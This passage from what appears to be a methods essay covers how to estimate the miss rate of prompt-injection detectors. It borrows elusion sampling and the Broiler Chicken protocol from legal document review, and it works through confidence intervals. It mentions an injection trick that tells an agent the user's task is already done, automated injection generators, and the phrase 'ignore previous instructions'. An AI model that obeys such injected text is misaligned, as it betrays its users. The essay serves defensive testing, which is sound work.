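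Harmless formatting can change a detector's scores. AgentDojo's tools return records with a label before each value, such as a date or an amount. When Liu removed the labels, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20% to 7%, while its recall stayed at about 74%.

The injections should also differ in what they ask for, because a test with only one kind of goal could make a detector look much better or worse than it is. Liu compared detectors, again at a false alarm rate of 1%, on a benchmark that groups attacks by goal. Injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to catch. PIGuard, which had trained on inputs from the same benchmark, caught 93% of them, but the next best detector caught 39% and the others at most 20%. Sheltron, one of the detectors that caught at most 20%, caught 87% of the injections that changed how the model answered the user's own question.

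There are too many combinations of these choices to test each one thoroughly. Five positions, four lengths, three languages, three formats and ten kinds of attack make 1,800 combinations, and 299 plants in each would take 538,200 inputs. A more practical design draws the settings for each plant at random. With 3,000 plants, each position gets about 600 and each kind of attack about 300. That sample is too small to give a separate guarantee for, say, Chinese PDFs with an injection on the last page, but it will show whether misses cluster in one language or format.

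### Near-copies of one attack

The figure of 299 plants assumes independent trials. Most test sets contain far fewer independent attacks than injected inputs, because testers insert the same few texts into many carriers. Liu's main AgentDojo set has 432 injected outputs but only three attack templates. Liu calculated confidence intervals by resampling the individual outputs as if each were a separate attack, so the intervals are probably too narrow for attacks built on other templates.

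Automatic attack generators can produce thousands of different texts that may all use the same few tricks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two such tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn by trial and error to write injections that an agent will obey. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith produced 7,132 successful injections and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. If the injections were independent, either set would exceed the 2,995 needed to show a miss rate below 0.1%.

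Once either tool found a trick that worked, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already complete, it tended to use that trick repeatedly. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but these mechanisms measure variety in wording. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool could satisfy its mechanism by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Removing duplicates by comparing the words would therefore leave most of the repetition in place.

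He and colleagues compared strategies instead. A language model described how each successful injection redirected the agent, and an algorithm reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies. They measured how well these strategies explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, although the tool kept adding successful attacks. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine rounds. A tool they trained to look for new strategies reached about 0.60. That result is less persuasive than the early plateaus of the other two, because the tool's training used the same kind of score.

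There is also some evidence that the repetition matters in practice. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to resist the attacks in each set, then tested it against three new kinds of attack. The most successful of these worked on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on PISmith's larger set, compared with 11 of 40 against the model trained on RL-Hammer's. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, notes that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. Eight tasks is not a large difference, but the larger set gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons that He and colleagues ran.

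Testers can account for repetition among injections by treating each attack family, a group of injections that redirect the agent in the same way, as a single data point. They sort the injections into families before the test, plant several versions from each, and calculate each family's miss rate. They then average these rates and estimate the uncertainty from how much the rates vary between families.

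Suppose the team plants 30 injections from each of ten families. The detector catches everything in eight families, misses 3 of 30 in the ninth and misses 27 of 30 in the tenth. Overall, it misses 30 of 300, or 10%. If all 300 injections were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be 1.7 percentage points. But the miss rates of the ten families have a standard deviation of 28 points, and dividing that by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 9 points. The estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 11 independent injections.

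The average also hides the most useful result, that one family nearly always gets through. If that family made up 60% of real attacks and the other nine shared the rest equally, the overall miss rate would be 54% instead of 10%. Real attacks can be very unevenly distributed. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their 15,387 confirmed injections, and the most common one for 23%. The team should therefore report the miss rate for each family and state what mix of families any overall figure assumes.

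The same caution applies to a perfect score. If the detector catches all 300 plants, the usual calculation puts the miss rate below 1%. But if the versions within a family always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to ten trials, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 26%. To show a miss rate below 1% across families, the team would need one plant from each of 299 families, chosen at random from all those that attackers use. Khodayari and colleagues identified only 363 templates, many of which differ in wording more than in method, so there may not be 299 known families to draw from.

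### Whether planted injections resemble real ones

The main objection to planted tests is that they measure how well the detector catches the tester's attacks rather than real ones, which may be harder to catch. Testers often copy their attacks from public benchmarks, which the detector's developers may have trained on, and put them where they look out of place. Phan and colleagues illustrate injection with a passage about who designed a building, interrupted by an instruction to write an advertisement for Nike shoes. A real attacker has more reason to make the text fit its surroundings.

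Planted injections may also be harder to catch than real ones. Researchers try to write attacks that defeat defences, while many injections on the web are crude. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections they confirmed simply tried to override the agent's task, but that figure overstates how crude attacks are because their search relied on phrases such as "ignore previous instructions".

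The objection therefore weakens good results more than bad ones. A detector that misses many crude planted injections in realistic carriers has a serious weakness, because an attacker needs no skill to exploit it. Catching them all is much weaker evidence that the detector would stop skilled attackers, particularly those who write an injection with that detector in mind.

Other fields have used planted targets for decades. In software engineering, testers sometimes add faults to a program on purpose and see how many of them a review finds. This is called fault seeding, and it provides an estimate of how many real faults there are:

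real faults in total ≈ real faults found × (faults planted / planted faults found).

The company's team could use the same formula to estimate how many real injections its detector missed. Suppose the team adds 200 planted injections to a copy of its inputs, so that none of them can reach a working agent. The detector flags 160 of them, along with the 80 real injections the team has already confirmed. The estimated total is 80 × 200/160 = 100 real injections, so the detector missed an estimated 20.

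Applying fault seeding to injections in this way is an inference from the arithmetic, and it assumes that the detector catches real and planted injections at the same rate. The same assumption is the method's weak point in software, where a fault invented for a test may be easier or harder to find than one made by accident. If the detector catches 80% of planted injections but only 40% of real ones, the 80 real injections it caught came from a total of 200, and it missed 120. The flagged inputs would look the same to the team whether the detector had missed 20 real injections, as equal rates would imply, or 120.

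Airport security partly solves this problem with software that adds images of weapons and bombs to the X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. The images come from X-rays of actual weapons and replica bombs, so each one is realistic, but the mix won't match what attackers bring. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners and for noticing when someone's performance declines, as long as the mix is equally unrealistic for everyone.

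This reasoning carries over to injection detectors only in part. Comparing detectors on planted injections is risky, because their ranking can change completely from one set to another. In Liu's tests, Prismor caught 72% of the injections in AgentDojo and 15% of those in the simulated shop, while Sheltron caught 20% and 95%. Tracking one detector over time is safer. If its recall on a fixed set of planted injections drops after an update, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody knows its recall on real attacks. The set has to stay private, or the developer may train on it and raise the score without improving the detector.

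The use of real weapons in the X-ray images suggests that moving the text of real attacks into new carriers would make better planted injections. The 80 injections that the company's detector caught are a poor source, because the detector is known to recognise them. Injections found in other ways, such as through a user's complaint, an incident investigation or a different detector, are better.

Real injections also allow a direct check on the planted test. Suppose the team collects 60 of them without using its own detector, then runs the detector on the original inputs. If it catches 80% of the planted injections but only 27 of the 60 real ones (45%), the planted injections were too easy to catch. If it catches 45 of the 60 (75%), the sample is too small to tell whether the two rates really differ. The check covers only the kinds of injection that people or other detectors notice.

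## Sampling the inputs the detector passed

A planted test covers only the kinds of attack the team thought to plant. A random sample of the inputs the detector passed can find any other kinds, because every passed input has the same chance of selection whatever it contains. Litigators call this elusion sampling, or an elusion test.

### How litigators sample the discard pile

Philip Favro, a special master (an outside expert the court appointed to settle disputes over documents), describes a test for missed documents in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order in a patent case. The party that searched its own files draws documents at random from the discard pile, reads them and hands over any relevant ones. The two sides then discuss whether more searching is worthwhile. Courts had accepted this test some years earlier. In a 2018 case, the judge found it a reasonable and proportional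 way to check for documents that the agreed keywords had missed, according to the law firm Hunton's note *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*.

The sample leads to an estimate of recall in three steps:

elusion ≈ relevant documents in the sample / documents in the sample

missed documents ≈ elusion × size of the discard pile

recall ≈ documents found / (documents found + missed documents).

In the patent case, Deal Genius read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its discard pile and found two relevant ones. That is an elusion of 0.08%, or about 490 missed documents in the whole pile. O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro wrote that the 0.08% figure might therefore be "misleading" and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search.

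The order was sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence that anything went wrong with the sample. An elusion sample estimates how many relevant documents remain, but it is a very poor way to find them. A properly drawn sample of 2,397 documents from a pile of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time.

Favro gives the usual sample size as 1,000 to 2,400 documents. The upper figure comes from the standard formula for a 95% confidence level and a margin of error of two percentage points, 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 2,401. The 0.25 applies when half the documents are relevant. A two-point margin is useful in that case, but of little use when the share of relevant documents is a small fraction of 1%.

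### The Broiler Chicken protocol

The best-known protocol for this kind of test comes from an antitrust case against chicken producers. Gilbert (2018) issued it as an order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. Maura Grossman, the special master and a leading researcher on document review, also signed the order. The protocol applies once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents.

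The party first divides its collection into three piles. The first holds the documents it has identified as relevant, which it will produce to the other side unless they are legally privileged. The second holds the documents a human reviewer read and rejected. The third holds the documents nobody read because the review software ranked them too low. The party then draws 500 documents at random from the relevant pile, 500 from the rejected pile and 2,000 from the unread pile.

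It then mixes the 3,000 documents and gives them to an expert, normally a lawyer who knows the case. The expert codes each one as relevant or not, without knowing which pile it came from or how anyone coded it before. This blinding matters because a reader who knows a batch came from the discard pile expects to find nothing in it.

The party scales up each sample to the size of its pile. If N₁, N₂ and N₃ are the sizes of the produced, rejected and unreviewed piles, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the numbers of relevant documents in the three samples, then

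found ≈ N₁ × r₁ / 500

wrongly rejected ≈ N₂ × r₂ / 500

never reviewed ≈ N₃ × r₃ / 2,000

recall ≈ found / (found + wrongly rejected + never reviewed).

Suppose that a party has a million documents and gets these results:

| Pile | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant in pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produced | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by a reviewer | 50,000 | 500 | 25 | 2,500 |
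| Never reviewed | 850,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 17,000 |

Recall is about 90,000 / 109,500, or 82%.

The party must give the other side this estimate, a table showing how the expert coded each of the 3,000 documents, and a copy of every relevant document the review missed, except privileged ones. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate. The two sides also consider whether the missed documents are important and new, or only marginal and repetitive. If the rejected and unreviewed piles still hold a substantial number of important documents, the review continues and the party repeats the test.

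The protocol measures recall only within the collection it starts from and assumes that this collection is complete. If it isn't, overall recall can be much lower than the measured figure. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, a 2026 article published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, gives the example of a party that narrows its files with search terms that keep 50% of the relevant documents. The party then reviews the remaining files with a recall of 70%, so its overall recall is 35%.

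### Low elusion with low recall

In the worked example, 40 of the 2,000 documents sampled from the unreviewed pile were relevant, an elusion of 2%. If the produced pile had held 10,000 documents instead of 100,000, and everything else had stayed the same, the party would have found about 9,000 relevant documents, and recall would have been 9,000 / 28,500, or 32%. Elusion would still have been 2%, because it depends only on the unreviewed pile.

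ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* shows the same effect. Two reviews each leave 100,000 documents unread, and each draws a sample of 383 from them that contains five relevant ones. Each review has therefore missed between 400 and 3,000 relevant documents. The review that found 30,000 relevant documents has a recall of at least 91%, while the one that found 4,000 could have a recall as low as 57%.

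The article's remedy is to work backwards from the recall that the party wants to show. If the party has found T relevant documents and wants to show a recall of at least R, it can have missed at most

T × (1 − R) / R.

If the party has found 4,000 relevant documents and its target is 75%, it can have missed at most 1,333. Among 100,000 unread documents, that is an elusion of 1.33%, and the sample has to be large enough to rule out a higher rate. The article calculates that a sample of 1,078 documents is enough if no more than seven of them are relevant. The party therefore needs to know how many relevant documents it has found before it can choose a sample size.

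### What an elusion sample leaves out

Many parties sample only the unreviewed pile. They then have to assume that the human reviewers made no mistakes, meaning that every produced document is relevant and every rejected one is irrelevant. In the worked example, this shortcut gives a recall of 100,000 / 117,000, or 85%, which is only three percentage points too high because the reviewers made few errors.

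With careless reviewers, the error is much larger. *The Elusion Illusion* describes a review in which an elusion sample alone suggests a recall of 76%, but all three samples together give 37%. The difference comes almost entirely from the rejected pile, where 40% of the documents are relevant. The 40% figure is an extreme assumption, and the article's author, Douglas Forrest, has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who usually want stricter tests.

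Real reviews have also shown large gaps, though. In *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024) studied 169,000 documents from an Irish lawsuit over an insurance company's failure. Barristers searched the documents with a commercial review tool, and the team estimated recall in two ways. The original reviewers read an elusion sample, and an independent reader blindly coded a sample drawn from all the piles. For five of the six document requests with both estimates, recall was 16 to 36 percentage points higher with the elusion sample. The largest gap was between 91% from the elusion sample and 55% from the broader one.

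In the sixth request the elusion sample gave the lower figure, 40% compared with 54%, so the bias isn't always in the same direction. Part of the difference also came from who read the samples, since an independent reader of the same elusion samples often reached quite different results. The researchers weren't neutral either, because two of the five, Grossman and Gordon Cormack, had developed the rival tool in the comparison.

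A study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026 shows more clearly how an elusion sample can go wrong. As Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR*, a team of 24 people reviewed 45,004 documents from an archive about opioid marketing, using software that learned from their decisions. The standard check of the discard pile found nothing relevant, so the estimated recall was 100%. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection, without knowing how the team had coded them. He judged 73 relevant, and the team had found only 64% of these.

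Human reviewers had presumably seen most of the missing documents and wrongly rejected them. Each wrong rejection removed a relevant document from the set that the elusion sample covered, and the software then trained on that decision as if it were correct.

Elusion looked low even when the researchers measured it across everything the team had treated as irrelevant. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, reports 3% for the team and 1% for a generative AI tool that reviewed the same documents. The AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents and the team found 64%, so a gap of two percentage points in elusion corresponded to a gap of 24 points in recall.

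Some judges have responded by requiring samples from every pile. In April 2025 a New Jersey court considered whether Express Scripts, a defendant in an insulin pricing case, could leave documents that had been through quality control out of its validation sample. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the judge feared this would make the recall figure unreliable and ordered the company to follow the Broiler Chicken protocol across the full set of documents.

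### The three piles of an injection detector

Applying these samples to an injection detector is again an inference from the litigation method. The company in the running example also has three piles: 80 flagged inputs the team confirmed as injections, 5,000 flagged inputs it dismissed as false alarms, and 994,920 inputs the detector passed.

The dismissed inputs are worth checking for the same reason as in litigation. If the team wrongly dismissed ten real injections, there would be 110 injections in total, of which the detector flagged 90 and missed 20. The detector's recall would be 82%, but the company would have caught only 80 of the 110, or 73%. An elusion sample of the passed inputs would not include those ten, because the detector flagged them. If the company also retrained its detector on the team's verdicts, it would repeat the mistake that the Redgrave study uncovered. A system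 that automatically blocks every flagged input doesn't have this problem, because no reviewer can dismiss a real injection.

This estimate also assumes that the collection is complete. If the company screens web pages and email but lets its agents read calendar invitations directly, an injection in an invitation belongs to none of the three piles. The team should either count such inputs as passed or state that the estimate leaves them out.

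Sampling is also easier in litigation because the parties have to preserve their documents. But a web page may change an hour after an agent reads it, or an attacker may show one version to agents and another to people. To draw a fair sample later, the team needs to store exactly what the detector screened.

An elusion sample has one advantage over a planted test. When planted injections are near-copies of the same attack, the evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests. An elusion sample's bound on the number of missed inputs is valid whether the 20 missed injections are all alike or all different, because the random draw gives each input an equal chance of selection. The bound therefore covers whatever attacks are actually there, including kinds that nobody has described.

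### How many passed inputs the team must read

The analogy fails on sample size because injections are much rarer than relevant documents. In the Broiler Chicken example, 2,000 unreviewed documents contain 40 relevant ones, while 2,000 passed inputs in the running example contain an average of 0.04 injections. Each input also takes longer to read. O'Halloran and colleagues assume that a reviewer can read about 300 documents a day, so one lawyer could finish the 3,000 documents of the Broiler Chicken sample in ten working days. Reading 3,000 inputs of 100,000 tokens each would take 15,000 hours.

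Suppose that the team follows legal custom and reads 2,400 inputs from the passed pile, at a cost of 12,000 hours. The pile contains 20 injections, and the chance that none of them is in the sample is

(1 − 2,400 / 994,920)²⁰ ≈ 95%.

By the rule of three, a sample with no injections puts elusion below 3/2,400, or 0.125%. The detector could still have missed up to about 1,240 injections. It caught 80, so its recall is above 80/1,320, or about 6%.

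The simple estimate that litigators use would be misleading here, because no possible result of the sample gives a figure close to the true recall of 80%. If the sample contains no injections, the formula gives a recall of 100%, as it did in the Redgrave study. If the sample contains one, the team scales it up to about 415 missed injections and gets a recall of 16%.

To find out how many inputs it would need, the team can work backwards as before. With 80 injections caught, a recall of at least 80% allows for at most 80 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 20 misses. That is an elusion of about 0.002%, and by the rule of three the team has to read

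3 × 994,920 / 20 ≈ 149,000 inputs

without finding a single injection.

The rule of three treats the pile as if it were endless, which makes it slightly too cautious when the sample is a large part of the pile. A more exact calculation starts from the share f of the pile that the team reads. Each missed injection has a chance of 1 − f of staying out of the sample, so M missed injections all stay out with a probability of about (1 − f)^M. To show that there are no more than 20 misses, the team must rule out 21:

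(1 − f)²¹ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 13.3%.

That is about 132,000 inputs, which would take 660,000 hours to read. At 2,000 hours a year each, 330 people would need a year. The table gives the same calculation for other targets.

| Recall to be shown | Most misses allowed | Inputs to read without finding an injection | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 9,200 | 46,000 |
| 50% | 80 | 36,000 | 180,000 |
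| 80% | 20 | 132,000 | 660,000 |
| 90% | 8 | 282,000 | 1,410,000 |

Even with a sample of 132,000 inputs, the detector in the running example would probably fail. Its recall is exactly 80%, which meets the target, but it fails if the sample includes any of its 20 misses. The chance that the sample includes none of them is (1 − 0.133)²⁰, or about 6%. A detector that caught the same 80 injections and missed only five, for a recall of 94%, would still fail about half the time.

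The team could make the test fairer by allowing a few injections in the sample, but the sample would then have to be larger. Suppose a detector caught 80 injections and missed ten, for a recall of 89%. To have at least a four-in-five chance of showing that its recall is 80% or more, the team would need to read about half the inputs the detector passed. With a sample that size, the team could find up to six injections and still rule out 21 misses among all the passed inputs, which would put recall below 80%.

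Waiting for more data doesn't help either. If the company collected ten million inputs at the same rates, the detector would catch 800 injections and miss 200, and the team would still have to read about 147,000 passed inputs without finding an injection. That sample would be a much smaller share of the passed inputs, but its required size depends mainly on how rare the misses are. If the original million inputs contained ten times as many attacks, the team would have to read only about 15,000.

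Sampling from all one million inputs, without separating the piles, would be even less efficient. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a single random sample for most legal reviews, but they warn that it must contain 385 relevant documents to estimate recall to within five percentage points. Lawyers often mistake this for a total sample of 385 documents. At one injection in 10,000 inputs, collecting 385 injections would take 3.85 million inputs, nearly four times as many as the company has.

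These figures also assume that the readers recognise every injection they see, but people and language models often miss them. A language model could read the text much faster than a person, but it would in effect be a second detector with its own unknown miss rate. More refined confidence intervals would change the figures somewhat, but not their scale.

### Reading windows instead of whole inputs

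An injection may be only 50 tokens long, so reading an entire 100,000-token input to look for one seems wasteful. The team could instead draw 512-token windows at random from all the passed inputs. Each window takes about a minute and a half to read, compared with five hours for an entire input.

But a window is also much less likely to contain an injection. The 994,920 passed inputs make about 195 million windows. If each of the 20 missed injections lies within a single window, 20 of these windows contain one. By the rule of three, the team has to read

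3 × 195,000,000 / 20 ≈ 29 million windows

without finding an injection. At 512 tokens each, that is about 15 billion tokens. Reading 149,000 whole inputs of 100,000 tokens also comes to about 15 billion. Cutting the text into 196 pieces makes each piece 196 times quicker to read and 196 times less likely to contain the injection, so nothing is gained. The more exact calculation reduces both totals to about 13 billion.

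If each missed input contained the same injection in three separate windows, sampling windows would give the team three chances to find it, and the team could read about a third as much text. But it can't assume such repetition when setting the sample size, because it doesn't know how the missed injections are written, and a single copy may be enough to hijack an agent.

Some injections are also harder for people to recognise when they read only a window, because they can't see the context elsewhere in the input. Detectors that score windows have the same problem. If readers open the full input whenever a window looks doubtful, they lose some of the time they saved, and they will still pass over windows that look harmless.

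## Confidence intervals for recall

An elusion sample estimates a simple proportion, the share of passed inputs that contain an injection. Recall is harder to pin down because the unknown number of misses is part of its denominator:

recall = caught / (caught + missed).

The company in the running example reviewed every flagged input, so it knows that its detector caught 80 injections and has to estimate only the misses. In a lawsuit, a party usually estimates both how many relevant documents it found and how many it missed, because it samples the documents it produced as well as those it discarded. Recall is then a ratio of estimates, which is unreliable when the samples are small.

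Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example. A search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant, and leaves behind 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. A reader then samples 100 documents from each pile. If the retrieved sample contains the expected 50 relevant documents, the estimate depends on the other sample as follows:

| Relevant documents in the unretrieved sample | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
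|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 25% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 17% |

A sample with two fewer missed documents than expected raises the recall estimate by 25 percentage points, while one with two more lowers it by only eight, so the errors don't cancel out. Over many samples the average estimate is 31%, and about one sample in twenty contains no missed documents and gives an estimate of 100%.

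### The number of injections in the sample

Suppose the team reads a random sample of all its inputs, both flagged and passed, and checks which injections in the sample the detector caught. Each injection is one trial for estimating recall. The clean inputs provide no information about recall, however many there are.

In ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, Lilith Bat-Leah compares two samples of 383 documents. One contains 123 relevant documents, of which the software found 92. The other contains eight, of which it found six. Recall is 75% in both, but the 95% interval is 66% to 82% for the first sample and 35% to 97% for the second. Bat-Leah also writes that every value inside such an interval is equally likely, which is wrong because a recall near 75% fits either sample much better than one near the ends of its interval.

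If one input in 10,000 contains an injection, the team would need a random sample of about 500,000 inputs to get 50 injections. That is half of the company's inputs, and reading them would take 2.5 million hours. If the detector caught 40 of the 50, the 95% interval for recall would still run from 67% to 89%. Halving its width would take about 200 injections, which would require a sample of about two million inputs. A test with 50 planted injections gives an equally narrow interval with almost no reading, but only for recall on the kinds of injection the team planted.

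### "95% confidence, plus or minus 2%"

Litigants often agree to use a sample with a 95% confidence level and a 2% margin of error. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, object that these terms specify little more than a sample size of about 2,400. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), they add that the real margin for recall is several times wider. Such a sample "may identify a major failure, but cannot guarantee success".

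The 2% margin means two percentage points of all the inputs in the group sampled. For the 994,920 inputs the detector passed, that is plus or minus about 19,900 inputs, far more than the 20 attacks it actually missed. For a rare item, the useful margin depends on how many examples the sample contains, so nobody can set it in advance.

Grossman and Cormack give an example of an event almost as rare as the missed injections. On a given day, about 617 of 38 million Canadians receive a cancer diagnosis. A survey of 2,400 people would very probably find none of them, and the 95% interval would then run from 0 to 0.15%, or from 0 to 57,000 diagnoses. Grossman and Cormack conclude that simple sampling can't give a meaningful estimate in such a case.

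They still use 2,400 documents in their model protocol, which adapts the Broiler Chicken order, because that total is customary and should be adequate for most lawsuits. The total consists of 400 documents that the review produced, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded.

### Three intervals for a planted test

In a planted test, the team knows how many injections there are, so the miss rate is an ordinary proportion and standard methods apply. For example, Attention Tracker missed 3 of 100 injections in LongPIBench's synthetic papers.

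Let x be the number of misses, n the number of injections and p̂ = x/n. The textbook formula, called the Wald interval, is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For 3 misses in 100, the Wald formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible values. With no misses it gives 0 ± 0, which would mean the detector is certain to be perfect. The formula can also fail in large samples. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates how often the interval contains the true rate when that rate is 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 trials, but only 79.2% of the time with 592, because the interval for one event just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials and falls just short with 592.

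The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, works directly from the binomial distribution. Its upper end is the miss rate at which x or fewer misses would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (n choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = 0.025, summing from k = 0 to x.

The interval's lower end is the miss rate at which x or more misses would happen only 2.5% of the time. Software computes both ends from the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The interval runs from B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x), where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the area under the curve with parameters a and b lies.

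The Wilson interval uses the bell curve, but it takes the spread from each candidate miss rate instead of from the observed one. With z = 1.96, it is

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z√n/(n + z²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n)).

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing beliefs about the miss rate before the test, and updates it with the results. The Jeffreys prior is the beta distribution with both parameters equal to ½, and the interval runs from B(0.025; x + ½, n − x + ½) to B(0.975; x + ½, n − x + ½). When x is zero, the lower end is set to zero.

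| Method | 95% interval for the miss rate | Same interval as recall |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.6% to 8.5% | 91.5% to 99.4% |
| Wilson | 1.0% to 8.5% | 91.5% to 99.0% |
| Jeffreys | 0.9% to 7.8% | 92.2% to 99.1% |

The methods give nearly the same intervals here, and the choice between them matters less than the fact that all 100 papers seem to contain the same attack.

A 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time whatever that value is, and so usually more often. For samples of 20, Webber calculates that its average coverage, the share of samples in which the interval contains the true value, is 97.7%, compared with 95.3% for Wilson, 95.1% for Jeffreys and 85.1% for Wald. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and recommend it only to someone who needs the guarantee. The guarantee requires a wider interval or, as *The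 cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates, a larger sample for the same width.

### One-sided and two-sided bounds

Each of these intervals is two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which suits someone who wants to know both how good and how bad the detector might be. A safety claim that "recall is at least R" is false only if recall is below R, so it needs a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% at the lower end.

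For 3 misses in 100, the one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the miss rate is 7.6%, while the two-sided interval's upper limit is 8.5%. The team can therefore claim a recall of at least 92.4% with 95% confidence. The two-sided figure of 91.5% is also a valid lower bound, but with 97.5% confidence. Grossman and Cormack get 0.15% from a sample of 2,400 with nothing found, while the rule of three gives 0.125%, because their bound is two-sided and the rule of three is one-sided.

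The team should choose which kind of bound to give before it sees the results, and state the choice in its report. A critic who wants to show that recall is below some figure needs an upper bound on recall. An elusion sample with no injections can't provide one, because it is consistent with perfect recall.

One-sided bounds are harder to get right than two-sided intervals. Liu and Kott (2009) point out in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion* that the distribution of a sample proportion is skewed. In a two-sided interval, too many errors at one end can be offset by too few at the other, so the total error rate still looks correct, but a one-sided bound has only one end, so nothing offsets its errors.

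### Webber's comparison of methods for recall

When the numbers of found and missed documents are both estimates, none of the three formulas applies directly. Webber compared nine ways to build a two-sided 95% interval for recall from two random samples, one from the retrieved documents and one from the rest.

The simplest approach, which he calls the naive binomial, applies the Wald formula as if every relevant document had the same chance of being in the sample. That is untrue whenever the party samples the two piles at different rates. The method in use among lawyers at the time was a normal approximation. It estimates the uncertainty in each pile and combines the two. If F and M are the estimated numbers found and missed, then

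Var(recall) ≈ [M² × Var(F) + F² × Var(M)] / (F + M)⁴.

This method works acceptably when both samples contain many relevant documents. In the Broiler Chicken protocol's worked example, it gives a recall of 82% ± 4 points. But if the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, both M and its estimated variance are zero, and the interval is 100% ± 0. Two of Webber's variants try to fix this by adding one or two imaginary relevant documents, and the same number of irrelevant ones, to each sample.

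Another method, due to Koopman, puts an interval on the ratio of two proportions and converts it to recall. The other four methods are Bayesian. One uses the Jeffreys prior for each pile. The remaining three differ only in their priors. They use the beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for each pile being finite and the reader having already seen part of it.

Webber tested the methods on 1,000 simulated collections for each of three scenarios. He drew 1,000 pairs of samples from each collection and counted how often each interval contained the true recall. The "neutral" scenario has a prevalence of 2% to 80%. The "legal" scenario imitates large lawsuits, with at least 500,000 documents and a prevalence of 0.3% to 11.5%. The "small" scenario has at most 10,000 documents, and the samples include a large part of the collection.

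| Method | Coverage, neutral | Coverage, legal | Coverage, small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive binomial | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Normal, adding one | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Normal, adding two | 95% | 83% | 93% |
| Koopman | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Jeffreys prior for each pile | 95% | 95% | 92% |
| Beta-binomial, each of three priors | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The naive and normal methods failed where relevant documents were rarest, and in some collections they did far worse than these averages. Adding two documents made the results worse because two is a lot when the true number in the sample is close to zero. In the running example, two imaginary injections among the 2,400 inputs would scale up to about 830 misses, when the true number is 20.

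Webber recommends the beta-binomial method with both parameters of the prior set to ½, which he calls the half prior. For each pile, a computer starts from this prior, updates it with the sample, and draws a plausible number of relevant documents. It calculates recall from the two numbers, repeats the process 40,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the unretrieved sample contains nothing relevant, the upper end becomes 100%. The other two beta-binomial priors did about as well on average, but one tended to understate recall and the other to overstate it. Webber also advises doing most of the reading, typically about 80%, in the unretrieved pile.

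Applying his results to injection detectors requires extrapolation, because the running example's prevalence of 0.01% is thirty times lower than the lowest he tested. If the team reads 2,400 passed inputs and finds no injections, the half prior gives an interval for recall of about 7% to 100%. With 20 misses among all the passed inputs, the team finds nothing 95% of the time, and the interval then contains the true recall of 80%. In the other 5% of cases, the team finds at least one injection. Finding one gives an interval of about 4% to 64%, which excludes the true recall. The method therefore has the correct coverage, but its interval almost always rules out only recall below about 7%.

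### When the sample contains no misses

For a safety claim, the team needs the one-sided bound from the same 2,400 inputs. The exact method and the rule of three both give at most about 1,240 misses and a recall above 6.0%. A Jeffreys prior gives at most about 796 misses and a recall above 9.1%. The choice of method alone therefore raises the lower bound on recall by about half.

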